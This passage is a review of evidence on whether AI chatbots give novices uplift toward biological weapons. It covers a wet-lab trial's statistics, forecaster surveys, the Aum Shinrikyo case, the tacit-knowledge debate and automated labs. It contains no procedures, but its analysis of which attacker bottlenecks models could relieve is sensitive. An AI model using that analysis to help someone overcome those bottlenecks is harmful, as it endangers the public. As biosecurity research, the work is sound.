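The pooled figure is useful but should carry less weight than a planned result, because Hong and colleagues chose to calculate it after seeing that the main analysis was largely uninformative. It also treats five tasks as representative of laboratory work in general, which is a small number for judging how much uplift varies between tasks. The finding that models probably did not more than triple novices' success on a typical task is fairly secure, but the estimate of 1.42 could easily change substantially in either direction.

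Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead on 21 of them, all except final completion of the cloning task. These 21 leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead carries over into later counts. A second Bayesian analysis, which treated each person's furthest step as a single result, put the probability that models helped people get further at between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

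This step-by-step analysis is also exploratory. The registered plan did include one halfway milestone for each task. On these, the model group was ahead in cell culture, cloning and RNA measurement and level in virus production, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Overall, the evidence suggests that models helped people start and make progress but did not reliably help them finish. An unfinished procedure does not produce a weapon, though someone who has got most of the way in eight weeks might finish with more time.

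### Why the trial lost its power

Hong and colleagues planned for far more successes, assuming from pilot simulations that 18.8 percent of the internet-only group and 40.4 percent of the model group would complete the core sequence. At those rates, 75 people in each group would have given the trial a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference.

The simulations assumed a 53 percent success rate for cell culture with only the internet, close to the actual 55 percent. They greatly overestimated success on the other two core tasks, assuming 58.5 percent for cloning and 42 percent for virus production, when the actual rates were 18 and 12 percent.

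With so few successes, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise in the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent. It had a 73 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17.5 percent. An 80 percent chance of detecting the smaller rise would require more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had. The null result is therefore good evidence against the large gain the researchers had planned for, but only weak evidence against a doubling.

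Many other people had also expected more successes. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a companion survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Before the results were known, 77 people predicted how many participants would complete the core sequence: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

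| Median forecast | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists made the largest errors, mostly because they expected novices to do more than four times as well with the internet alone as they did. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how hard it was to learn. But virologists expected the smallest proportional gain from the models. Their two medians imply a ratio of about 1.3, close to the trial's pooled estimate, while the superforecasters' medians imply about 2. Parry and colleagues warn that 17 virologists are too few to support firm conclusions about which kind of expertise predicts best.

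The forecasters also estimated the probability that in 2028 people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3 percent before they saw the trial's results and 0.2 percent afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. A small change is reasonable because the trial could rule out little and many other things have to go wrong for an outbreak to happen.

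### Why the models did not help more

The models often gave wrong advice, which mattered most in the cloning task. People with models could get step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but cloning also required them to analyse DNA sequences and choose matching materials, and the models frequently got both wrong. The model group requested its first materials sooner than the internet-only group but was no quicker to request the right ones.

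Participants may also have used the models badly. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text by which companies measure usage. Forty percent never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failing experiment might have been the easiest way to show what was wrong. METR, whose researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of the trial, suggests that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well.

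If poor use of the models were the main problem, heavier users should have done better. In cell culture, the odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each standard step up in usage, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so the trial could neither confirm nor rule out a benefit from heavier use. The UK AI Security Institute did find that heavier users did better in its own laboratory studies, though that may be because keener participants asked more questions.

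Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, so some laboratory skills may be easier to learn by watching than by reading. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less confident that the models were helping them, while people without models became more confident that a model would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the drop in confidence probably reflects disappointment with the models more than tiredness with the tasks.

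Yet models gave their clearest benefit in cell culture, which depends heavily on careful technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. People normally learn these skills from a mentor, but more than half the internet-only group still succeeded at the task. Cloning, the only task in which the model group did worse, included a stage that people could complete entirely at a computer. The results therefore do not fit a simple division in which models help with knowledge but not with physical skill.

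### What the transcripts showed

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of that computer stage, using the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. A wrong choice made success impossible, however good their technique.

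Sixty people in the model group asked for materials, and 56 of them included the right ones in their requests. Many of the 56 had also asked for wrong pieces of DNA, so the requests alone didn't show which pieces they used, but their notebooks did. The original analysis relied on the requests, which suggested that hardly anyone failed at this stage. Since only 12 people completed the task, that implied most had failed at the bench.

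Rodriguez and colleagues checked each person's last attempt and found that 27 people had used a wrong combination and four more had used the right pieces with an unsuitable method. Only 29 could have succeeded, and the 12 who did are 41 percent of that group, compared with 21 percent of the original 56. Of the 48 people who asked for materials but did not finish, 31 had a plan that could not have worked.

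Some of those 31 would probably have failed at the bench too, so Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41 percent as an upper bound on the hands-on success rate. If all 60 people had started with a sound plan and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group would have completed the cloning task, or 32 percent, compared with 18 percent of the internet-only group. People who chose correctly were probably more capable than those who did not, so the true figure would be lower.

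Only 14 of the 77 people in the model group succeeded at virus production, so even perfect advice on cloning alone could not have raised the share who completed all three core tasks above 18 percent.

In the reanalysis, Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly written questions much better. The second improvement may matter more for novices, who often do not know which details to include. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift.

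The reanalysis is good evidence that the 2025 trial understates what current models could do on this part of the cloning task. It is weaker evidence about uplift as a whole, because a better answer helps only if the person trusts it, understands it and can carry it out. Uplift also depends on how often people with only the internet get the same choices wrong. The reanalysis does weaken the view that the trial proved hands-on skill is the main barrier, a view that is part of a longer dispute over tacit knowledge.

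### What the trial left out

Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, so the trial did not test whether models help people obtain them. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that a participant who succeeded could have set up a working laboratory or carried out a whole project alone.

Hong and colleagues also kept the tasks separate for safety. Participants received fresh materials for each task, so they did not have to use the product of one in the next. When the stages of a project are connected, a small fault at one stage can spoil a later one, and the person doing the work may not know where the fault occurred. The trial could not show whether models help people trace such faults. The researchers made the cloning task simpler than it usually is in real research, and according to Active Site, the virus was easier to build than influenza.

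These simplifications probably made success easier than it would be for an attacker, while other conditions made it harder. Participants worked alone, could not ask anyone for advice and could not study the subject outside sessions. They also used ordinary chatbots, and developers have since built specialised biology systems that make fewer errors when analysing sequences. Hong and colleagues say their results should not be used to estimate the worst case.

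The trial tested only novices, so it provides no direct evidence on whether models help trained scientists. METR wants researchers to start piloting studies of expert teams now.

### Cost, timing and a second trial

The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. METR considers staff a bigger obstacle than cost, especially people who can organise a study of this size. This one took four people more than a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so a trial that has already recruited its participants could add another model cheaply.

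The trial's lag behind new models is harder to fix. Participants received two of the four frontier models released during the eight weeks. They got GPT-5 with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The results appeared six months after the trial ended. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for models released in between.

Researchers now know roughly how novices perform with only the internet, which specialists had disagreed about, so they could choose the number of participants in a second trial accordingly. Before the bench work began, they could also score whether each plan would work, which would separate bad advice from bad technique.

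Active Site has said that it intends to repeat the study. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters, who had seen the 2025 results, what a repeat would find. The median forecaster expected 7 percent of the model group to complete the core sequence in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. The forecasters said that if 25 percent of participants completed it with models and 5 percent without, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise to 0.7 percent. The forecasts of 7 and 11 percent assume slow progress from a low base, and they came before the transcript reanalysis showed how many of the 2025 failures began with a mistake on paper.

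## Aum Shinrikyo and the dispute over hands-on skill

Scholars of biological weapons were arguing about hands-on skill long before chatbots existed. The case they cite most often is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried for several years to make biological weapons and failed. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that several specialists brought it up when journalists asked them about AI in September 2026. They worry that a similar group might do better with a capable model to consult, but that depends partly on why Aum failed.

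### A rich cult without a working weapon

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Asahara preached that the world would soon end and later decided that the cult should hasten the end. In 1990 Aum spent millions of dollars on Japan's parliamentary elections and won almost no votes. Asahara then ordered his followers to obtain a biological weapon.

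The cult worked on two biological agents, with interruptions, until 1993, and released large amounts of material in and around Tokyo. The material is not known to have harmed anyone, including members who accidentally exposed themselves. Neighbours complained about one release, and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until 1995. In March of that year the cult released sarin, a chemical nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people (14 by some counts).

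Aum's biological weapons program did not fail for lack of money. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point says Aum had access to hundreds of millions of dollars from its followers, and Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives an estimate of $1 billion for the cult's wealth.

Accounts of its expertise differ more. Olvera, who writes for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, describes a team of specialists that included microbiologists. Bleek says the head of the biological programme had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine, then virology at doctoral level, but was not a microbiologist and lacked tacit knowledge of working with bacteria. If Bleek is right, this man was a trained scientist working just outside his field. The biosecurity experts who tried ChatGPT agent in 2025 thought it would be particularly useful to such people.

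### What historians blame

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Apparently nobody had previously questioned the key members in detail about the biological programme, because the Japanese authorities cared more about the chemical weapons that had killed people. Bleek worked on the early stages of the same study, so his account and Danzig's are not independent.

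Bleek thinks Aum's bungling contributed as much to its failure as the inherent difficulty of the task. Its members had short attention spans and paid little attention to technical problems. They released their first product even though their own tests of it showed no effect. He calls the failure "over determined", meaning that Aum probably went wrong early on but would have met several other obstacles if it had not.

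Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, put more weight on skill. In *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (Center for a New American Security, 2011), he says that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while a suitably trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe. Aum's record fits this contrast, since the group did produce a chemical weapon that killed people.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) that management, the organisation of work and the social environment held Aum back, just as they held back much larger state programmes. Secrecy makes these problems worse because it limits what people can tell each other. After police arrested three Aum leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, although the police did not know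 what the facilities were for.

Others have suggested that someone sabotaged the programme, or that one of the releases was only a rehearsal. The evidence does not settle the matter, and Bleek warns against generalising from such a strange group. He knows of only one other non-state attempt to make and spread weapons of this type, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. They killed five people, so such attacks can succeed on a small scale.

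Aum's failure is reassuring if making biological weapons is hard for everyone, but much less so if the cult was careless. Asahara concluded that American warnings about biological terrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into a dead end. Danzig and his colleagues were more worried about future groups, and compared the risk to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty but some are loaded (CNAS, 2011).

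### The argument from tacit knowledge

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, credits the economist Friedrich Hayek and the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi with the idea that some knowledge is hard to write down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, applied the idea to weapons. They argued that designing a nuclear weapon depends on people's skills, which documents don't contain, and that the world could therefore "uninvent" nuclear weapons in a limited sense. If designers retired without training successors, the skills would disappear, and a country that wanted the weapons again would have to partly reinvent them.

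Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that has not been put into words "and perhaps cannot" be. Much of the later dispute is about whether it can be. The comparison between nuclear weapons and biology is weakened by the fact that only a small number of people have ever designed nuclear weapons, while universities teach basic laboratory biology to many thousands of students a year. At least the ordinary biology skills are therefore in no danger of being lost.

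Ouagrham-Gormley and her closest collaborator, Kathleen Vogel, brought the argument to biology. Amesh Adalja, a physician, credits Vogel's book with identifying the need for tacit knowledge in making biological weapons. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015), he recalls that when he lectured on how available the materials and methods had become, someone almost always asked why no large attack had happened. He was not satisfied with his own answer until he read Ouagrham-Gormley's book.

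She argues that a written procedure contains only what its writers could express, and that it describes their laboratory rather than the reader's. In one Soviet case, scientists sent detailed instructions and samples to a second site, but the staff there could not make the product until members of the original team came to work beside them. Production there took five years, much of it spent adapting the process to local conditions.

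The knowledge is also spread across people. Individuals have skills, some of which they don't know they have. A team learns things by working together that no single member knows, and loses them when it breaks up. An organisation's habits can help people learn from mistakes or encourage people to hide mistakes. In a set of reviews of her book (*ISSF Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*), Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) describe how rigid planning and secrecy in the Soviet programme led some staff to fake results.

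But the Soviet Union still made biological agents by the ton. Her evidence therefore shows that poor organisation makes a programme slow and expensive, not that it stops a determined state. For a small group with less time and money, which is the case most relevant to terrorism, the same delays could end the project.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley extends the argument to chatbots. She writes that since the 1980s people have predicted that each new biological technology would remove the need for expertise, and that they now predict the same of AI. A model's answer is another written instruction. A novice cannot tell when it is wrong, and even a correct answer doesn't give the reader the skill to carry it out or adjust it to local conditions. She adds that most assessments cover only the first stage of the work, when a biological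 agent is still far from being a weapon.

### Why others think the barrier is weak

Jia and colleagues, the SecureBio scientists, answered this argument in October 2026. They agree that expert judgement takes years to acquire. Their objection is that "tacit knowledge" has become a single label for skills of very different difficulty, so the whole barrier looks as high as its hardest part. They rank the skills by how long they take to learn:

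| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They argue that an attacker taking the simplest route to causing harm would need only the foundational skills, so inexperience is not a reliable safeguard. Training material is easy to find, and many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. As evidence that ordinary people can learn, they cite the roughly 131,500 biological and biomedical degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, an engineering biology competition, each year.

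Those figures show that basic skills are common, but most of these people learned with teachers and equipment that a lone novice would not have. The figures also make the role of AI less clear, because if basic laboratory skill is already widespread and easy to gain, a chatbot cannot add much to it, and attacks must be rare for some other reason, such as lack of motive or of the harder skills. Jia and colleagues leave the effect of AI on these barriers to a later article. Their argument is strongest as a warning against complacency. The Active Site trial partly supports it, since more than half the novices without a model managed cell culture but very few completed the whole core sequence.

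Brent and McKelvey, in their 2025 RAND paper, go further and attack the concept of tacit knowledge itself. They argue that knowledge is tacit only as long as nobody has put it into words. They break technical success into smaller abilities, such as choosing between methods or responding to a setback, and argue that a model could give useful verbal guidance on each one. If so, a company that treats tacit knowledge as a safety margin will underestimate the danger. They want new tests that measure whether a model can guide someone through all the elements of a project.

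The main question is whether someone who learns each element of a skill can then perform it. A cyclist can list everything involved in staying upright, but a beginner who memorises the list will still fall off. Brent and McKelvey are probably right about judgement that experts could write down but usually don't, and models' high scores on troubleshooting tests support their view. Their method of breaking a skill into elements works less well for physical skill, and it captures little of what a team learns by working together.

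Their main historical example also comes from chemistry, where, according to Danzig, written instructions are more useful than they are in biology. It shows that a determined person can learn difficult technical work from online sources, but because it predates chatbots, it cannot show how much a model would add to those sources.

Others share their conclusion in milder terms. The Belfer Center at Harvard lists language models replacing previously tacit knowledge among the most immediate risks. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that scientists have not reached a consensus on the level of risk. Steph Guerra of RAND said one reason is that nobody can run the decisive experiment, because it would mean letting someone build a biological weapon.

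### Which bottlenecks a text model could relieve

The two sides often talk past each other because they have different obstacles in mind.

Manual skill is the obstacle a text model can do least about. It can explain a movement or comment on a photograph, but the user still has to practise. If Jia and colleagues are right that this takes weeks, manual skill may also be the least important obstacle in a project of a year or more, though it mattered more in studies that lasted days.

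A model could plausibly help most with troubleshooting. Common failures have documented causes, and a chatbot trained on the literature can suggest the likely ones in seconds to someone with no experienced colleague to ask. But the literature may not cover a failure peculiar to one laboratory.

Judgement means knowing whether a plan is sound, which result to believe and when to give up on an approach. Models can give advice on all of this, and newer ones make fewer of the planning mistakes that held novices back in the Active Site trial. But a user without judgement may trust bad advice or ignore good advice. Aum's leaders already had test results showing that their product did not work.

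Organisation covers recruiting people, keeping them working together, managing money and staying hidden. A chatbot can draft schedules and divide up tasks, but it can't make a frightened subordinate report bad news to a cult leader. If one model can stand in for several specialists, however, a group needs fewer members, which makes secrecy easier and leaves less to coordinate. Ouagrham-Gormley's point that no single person holds all the necessary knowledge applies less clearly to a person with a model trained on many fields, though the model has no experience of the group's own equipment, materials and past mistakes.

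Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of biological weapons is less well understood than the laboratory side, which most evaluations concentrate on. RAND's 2024 exercise is one of the few that covered operations, which it scored separately from biology.

Because these obstacles come one after another, help with a single one may change little. Suppose a project has six stages and a group has a 70 percent chance of getting through each. Its chance of finishing is about 12 percent (0.7⁶). If a model raises the chance at one stage to 90 percent, the overall chance rises only to about 15 percent. If it raises all six to 90 percent, the overall chance is about 53 percent.

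In practice, the stages are not independent, because able people tend to do well at all of them. A patient group can also repeat a failed stage. The calculation still helps explain how careful people can reach opposite conclusions. Ouagrham-Gormley sees technologies that improve only one stage, while Brent and McKelvey see a general adviser that improves every stage a little, which would be more dangerous than any narrow tool.

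### Robotic laboratories

Automation might remove the need for manual skill altogether. In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory. People set the goal, the model designed experiments, robots carried them out, and the model used the results to plan the next round. The system ran about 36,000 experiments this way. The routine steps required no manual skill from people, and the model could learn from its failures far faster than a novice at a bench.

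But the 36,000 experiments in one robotic laboratory were variations on a single type of procedure, which suits robots because it involves measuring and mixing many small samples in the same way. The project is good evidence that a model can improve a process by trial and error once someone has built the equipment and chosen the target. It provides little evidence about work in which each step differs from the last.

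Olvera stresses how much expertise goes into such systems. Engineers and scientists tune them over many rounds until they reproduce the small adjustments a skilled person makes without thinking, and each new workflow needs its own calibration. The work still depends on tacit knowledge, but the provider's staff hold it instead of the person giving the orders. She expects automated laboratories to incorporate more of this knowledge as they become more numerous and varied.

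Automated laboratories would matter most if outsiders could hire them. Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, notes that some analysts fear "cloud" laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, could one day produce weapons on demand. She thinks such assessments focus too much on the technology. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* takes the concern more seriously, and suggests that AI could make tacit knowledge less of a barrier as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised.

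A customer of such a laboratory would not need manual skill and would avoid some of the troubleshooting, but would still have to know what to ask for and how to judge the result. A model could help with both. However, the company can check who its customers are and refuse work it does not understand, while nobody checks a person working alone at a bench. How much protection this gives depends on how carefully companies check.

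A state or a rich organisation could avoid the check by building its own automated laboratory. For now it would need experts to build and calibrate the laboratory, so such automation helps groups that already have skilled staff more than it helps novices.

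## What the studies have in common and where they differ

If hands-on skill is a real barrier, chatbots should help people more with written tasks than with laboratory work. The published studies broadly fit that expectation, but they also differ in the age of the models, the safeguards, the number of participants and how researchers scored the work. The table covers studies that compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet. It leaves out exercises with no comparison group and Anthropic's eight-person laboratory pilot. Brackets show 95% intervals, some calculated from published scores.

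| Study | Participants | Number | Model | Setting | Outcome | Effect of having a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Mixed, in teams of three | 36 | Two unnamed 2023 models, refusals on | Planning | Viability of an attack plan, 1 to 9 | 0.22 points lower (−1.25 to +0.8) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Experts | 50 | GPT-4, refusals removed | Planning | Accuracy out of 10 | 0.88 points higher, not significant after correction |
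| OpenAI, 2024 | Students | 50 | GPT-4, refusals on | Planning | Accuracy out of 10 | 0.25 points higher, not significant |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | Novices | 10 | o1 | Laboratory | Finished a protein task in two attempts | 4 of 5 against 3 of 5 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Recruits from contracting firms | 8–10 per group | Claude Opus 4, safeguards removed | Planning | Average score for a plan | 2.53 times (1.4 to 4.4 at the widest) |
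| Anthropic, 2025 | Experts | 10 with the model | Claude Opus 4.5 | Planning | Average score for a virus protocol | 1.97 times |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Experts | 18 | Claude Mythos Preview, safeguards removed | Planning | Average score for a virus protocol | About 1.7 or 2.4 times, depending on the account |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Novices | – | Several | Planning | Wrote a feasible protocol | Odds ratio 4.7 (2.8 to 7.9) |
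| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Novices | 57 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others, refusals on | Written and coding tests | Right answers | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Novices | 153 | Mid-2025 models, safety classifiers off | Laboratory | Completed the core sequence | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Same trial, pooled afterwards | Novices | 153 | As above | Laboratory | Success at a typical task | Risk ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

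### The gap between paper and bench

Novices gained most on written questions and short protocols, where models roughly quadrupled the odds of success. People who wrote longer plans with recent models scored about 2 to 2.5 times as high as people who worked without those models. In hands-on lab work, the best estimate is a gain of about 40 percent on a typical task, but the data are also consistent with no gain.

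The last column mixes points, average marks, odds ratios and risk ratios. For this reason, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing estimates from different kinds of study. Converting the laboratory results to odds ratios removes part of the problem. On that scale, Active Site's five tasks range from about 0.8 for cloning to 1.8 for cell culture, all well below the 4.16 for the written tests, so the gap is not just a product of different units.

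The gap between the written and laboratory results looks smaller when measured in extra successes per 100 attempts. Models raised novices' accuracy on the written tests from about 5 percent to just over 17, a gain of 12 points. In cell culture, the laboratory task where models came closest to a clear benefit, the success rate rose from 55 to 69 percent, a gain of 14 points. The laboratory results look weak because of the harder tasks. The gain was about 6 points for virus production and 4 for RNA measurement, and in cloning the model group was 3 points behind.

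### Other explanations for the pattern

The age of the models explains some of the differences in results. Models from 2023 gave little or no measurable help with planning, while the ratio in Anthropic's expert trials rose from 1.32 to 1.97 over three successive models. But age cannot explain why results differed between written tests and laboratory work, because Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both had novices use models from the first half of 2025, mostly from the same three companies.

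Refusals probably made the early studies understate how much the models could help, since RAND's teams and OpenAI's students both lost time to them. Refusals cannot explain the weak laboratory results, because Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers. Novices on the written tests gained far more than those participants, even though their models sometimes refused.

Small samples are another possible explanation for the gap. Active Site's pooled estimate is more reliable than its main outcome because it uses 765 results, one for each participant on each task. Its interval goes up to a risk ratio of 2.62, while the interval for the written tests, converted from odds, starts at about 2.4. The two intervals barely overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

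Grading could have inflated the planning results. Zhang and colleagues report that responses from novices with models were about 38 words longer on average and more often set out in steps, though slightly less clear. Specialists grading a plan may give credit for that kind of thoroughness, and Anthropic chose and paid its own graders. But the novices' virology and pathogen tests were scored against answer keys, so style could not raise the scores, and the gains were still large. In the lab, staff measured physical samples without knowing who had made them.

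That leaves the type of task as the most likely main cause of the differences, although the division between written and physical tasks is only rough. Novices gained nothing on the long, entirely written virology design problem, and many of the cloning failures in Active Site's study began with a bad choice at a computer. The largest gains came mostly on questions that someone else had already framed, so novices avoided much of the difficulty of a long project, whether on paper or at the bench.

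### What a ratio means for 1,000 novices

In Active Site's trial, novices with only the internet completed the core sequence at a rate of 66 per 1,000. The estimated ratio of 1.42 would raise that to about 94. Across the interval of 0.74 to 2.62, the rate could be anywhere from about 49 (17 fewer) to about 173 (107 more).

The 1.42 estimate strictly applies to a typical single task. For the whole sequence, the trial's modelled estimate is 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35), which implies about 87 successes per 1,000 (range 46 to 155).

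These numbers come from people with a free, fully equipped laboratory. People without one would have a much lower baseline success rate. If one novice in 10,000 could succeed at a real project unaided, a ratio of 1.42 would add less than one success per 20,000 attempts, and 2.62 would add about three. By contrast, 553 in 1,000 already succeed at cell culture without a model, so the ratio there cannot exceed about 1.8.

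Estimating risk from an uplift ratio also requires the base rate of success for a real project and the number of people who would attempt one, and the trials measure neither.

### Gains over several steps

A modest gain can matter if it recurs at every step of a long project. Suppose a task has three independent steps and a novice has a 40 percent chance at each. About 64 novices in 1,000 would finish, close to the rate in Active Site's trial. If a model multiplied the chance at each step by 1.42, to about 57 percent, about 183 would finish. That is 2.9 times as many (1.42³), and with six such steps it would be 8.2 times as many.

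The estimate of 1.32 for Active Site's core sequence is lower than the 1.42 for a typical task, but this difference does not show whether gains compound across tasks. Participants received fresh materials for each task, so a better result in one did not improve the next. Models also gave no visible help with cloning, so there was less gain to compound.

The statistical model behind the estimate also allows for differences in skill between people, and the same few skilled people tended to succeed at everything. They have little room to improve, since someone with a 90 percent chance at each of three steps already finishes 73 percent of the time. Even a perfect assistant could multiply their chance of finishing by only 1.37. The estimate's interval, 0.69 to 2.35, is also too wide to distinguish strong compounding from none.

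Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Of the 42 people who managed cell culture without a model, nine (21 percent) went on to produce the virus, compared with 14 of 53 (26 percent) with models. The ratio of 1.54 for virus production is the product of a ratio of 1.25 for cell culture and 1.23 for virus production among those who passed cell culture. Gains that compound across steps would produce this pattern, but the numbers are small enough for chance to explain it. Comparing only the people who passed cell culture is also no longer a fair random comparison.

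A better test would be a harmless project of similar length in which novices had to use what they made at each stage to complete the next.

### Novices or experts

Nobody appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial of experts, and the evidence on them comes from written answers and plans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes work that came close, in which junior researchers carried out successful experiments with CRISPR-GPT, a system that plans gene-editing experiments. Their success does not measure uplift, because they might have succeeded without the system.

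Many people think the gap in evidence about trained people is the more urgent one. A trained person can ask precise questions, notice a wrong answer and carry out a correct one. A model that can help a novice finish a hard project has therefore probably been helping experts for some time, and trials with novices would detect the danger late.

A 2020 risk model by Sandberg and Nelson, published in *Health Security*, supports the focus on capable actors. It treats a biological attack as a chain of steps, all of which the attacker must complete. Peppin and colleagues summarise the chain as running from a malicious intention, through an idea and a living organism, to testing and release. Capable people are far rarer than novices, but their advantage multiplies with each step, so they can be the more likely source of an attack.

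Suppose 1,000 novices and 10 experts each attempt a six-step chain. With a 30 percent chance of success at each step, the novices would produce about 0.7 successes on average (1,000 × 0.3⁶). With an 80 percent chance, the experts would produce about 2.6 (10 × 0.8⁶). The experts are about one percent of those trying but account for more than three-quarters of the expected successes.

The same calculation also gives a reason to keep studying novices. If an AI model raised the novices' chance at each step to 40 percent and the experts' to 85, the novices would produce 4.1 successes and the experts 3.8. That would be a more than fivefold rise for the novices and a rise of less than half for the experts. Novices would also produce more successes if technology shortened the chain to three steps, with 27 to the experts' five or so, even without help from a model. So experts matter first in this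 calculation, but novices could overtake them quickly if AI helped at every step, which no trial has yet shown.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reaches a similar view of well-resourced groups and states. It adds that organised groups can pool their members' skills, and that laboratory insiders can avoid some of the checks that stop outsiders. It recommends that researchers report uplift separately for each kind of user.

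There is little evidence on how uplift changes with training. The biologists in OpenAI's study gained more than the students, but they used a less restricted model. In Active Site's cell culture task, models seemed to help people with more biology experience less. For each standard step up in experience, the gain in odds was about a third smaller, but the interval ran from two-thirds smaller to a third larger. No participant had more than two weeks of practice in the main methods, so the result does not extend to trained scientists.

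Experts also vary more than novices, which makes it hard to form equal groups. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing each expert's performance on two matched tasks, one with a model and one without, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten of their novices. The tasks would need to be equally hard but different enough that practice on one did not help much with the other.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, points out that a novice could use AI to design an experiment and leave the physical work to trained staff or an automated laboratory. An expert trial would still miss this case, in which the large gains on written tests would matter more. One study in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* covers part of this route. In three laboratory checks, a robot following scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini assembled DNA with the expected sequences.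 Nobody has yet measured how much a model helps a novice who hands over the bench work.

### The sceptical review of 2024

In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues argued that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. Some of them worked for Cohere and Mistral, which sell language models, and others for universities and research institutes. They examined two possible risks, that chatbots could give people better access to information and that specialised biological tools could help them design new agents.

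They concluded that chatbots added no meaningful risk by providing information, based on four early studies by the MIT classroom instructors, RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic. This evidence was weaker than they implied. They write in a summary table that every comparison with the internet found a non-significant increase, but the same table lists the significance of Anthropic's "minor uplift" as unclear, and RAND's teams with a model scored slightly lower on average.

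Later results on written tests and protocols have overturned this part of their case, at least for tasks of finding, combining and applying information.

Their second objection was that information is only an early part of what an attack requires. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to release the agent, and they cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. The laboratory trial is the best support for this argument so far, though the later reanalysis of participants' transcripts weakened that support somewhat.

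The estimate of 30,000 is also less reassuring if models can help people join that group. If a model brought one percent of three million people with some related training up to the same level, the number would double.

Peppin and colleagues were also sceptical of biological design tools, which they described as unreliable, short of good data and useful mainly to experts. Researchers have since used genome models to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Outside tests have also shown that leaving dangerous data out of a model's training gives only partial protection. However, the reviewers know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested. The claim that these tools mainly help skilled people has held up better than the claim that they are too weak to matter.

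Peppin and colleagues' advice on research has held up best. They asked for clear comparison groups, realistic conditions and analysis of the whole chain from idea to release. Active Site used clear comparison groups and partly realistic conditions, but there is still almost no analysis of the whole chain. Peppin and colleagues also wrote that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI could increase the danger, and described harm from AI as a future risk rather than an immediate threat.

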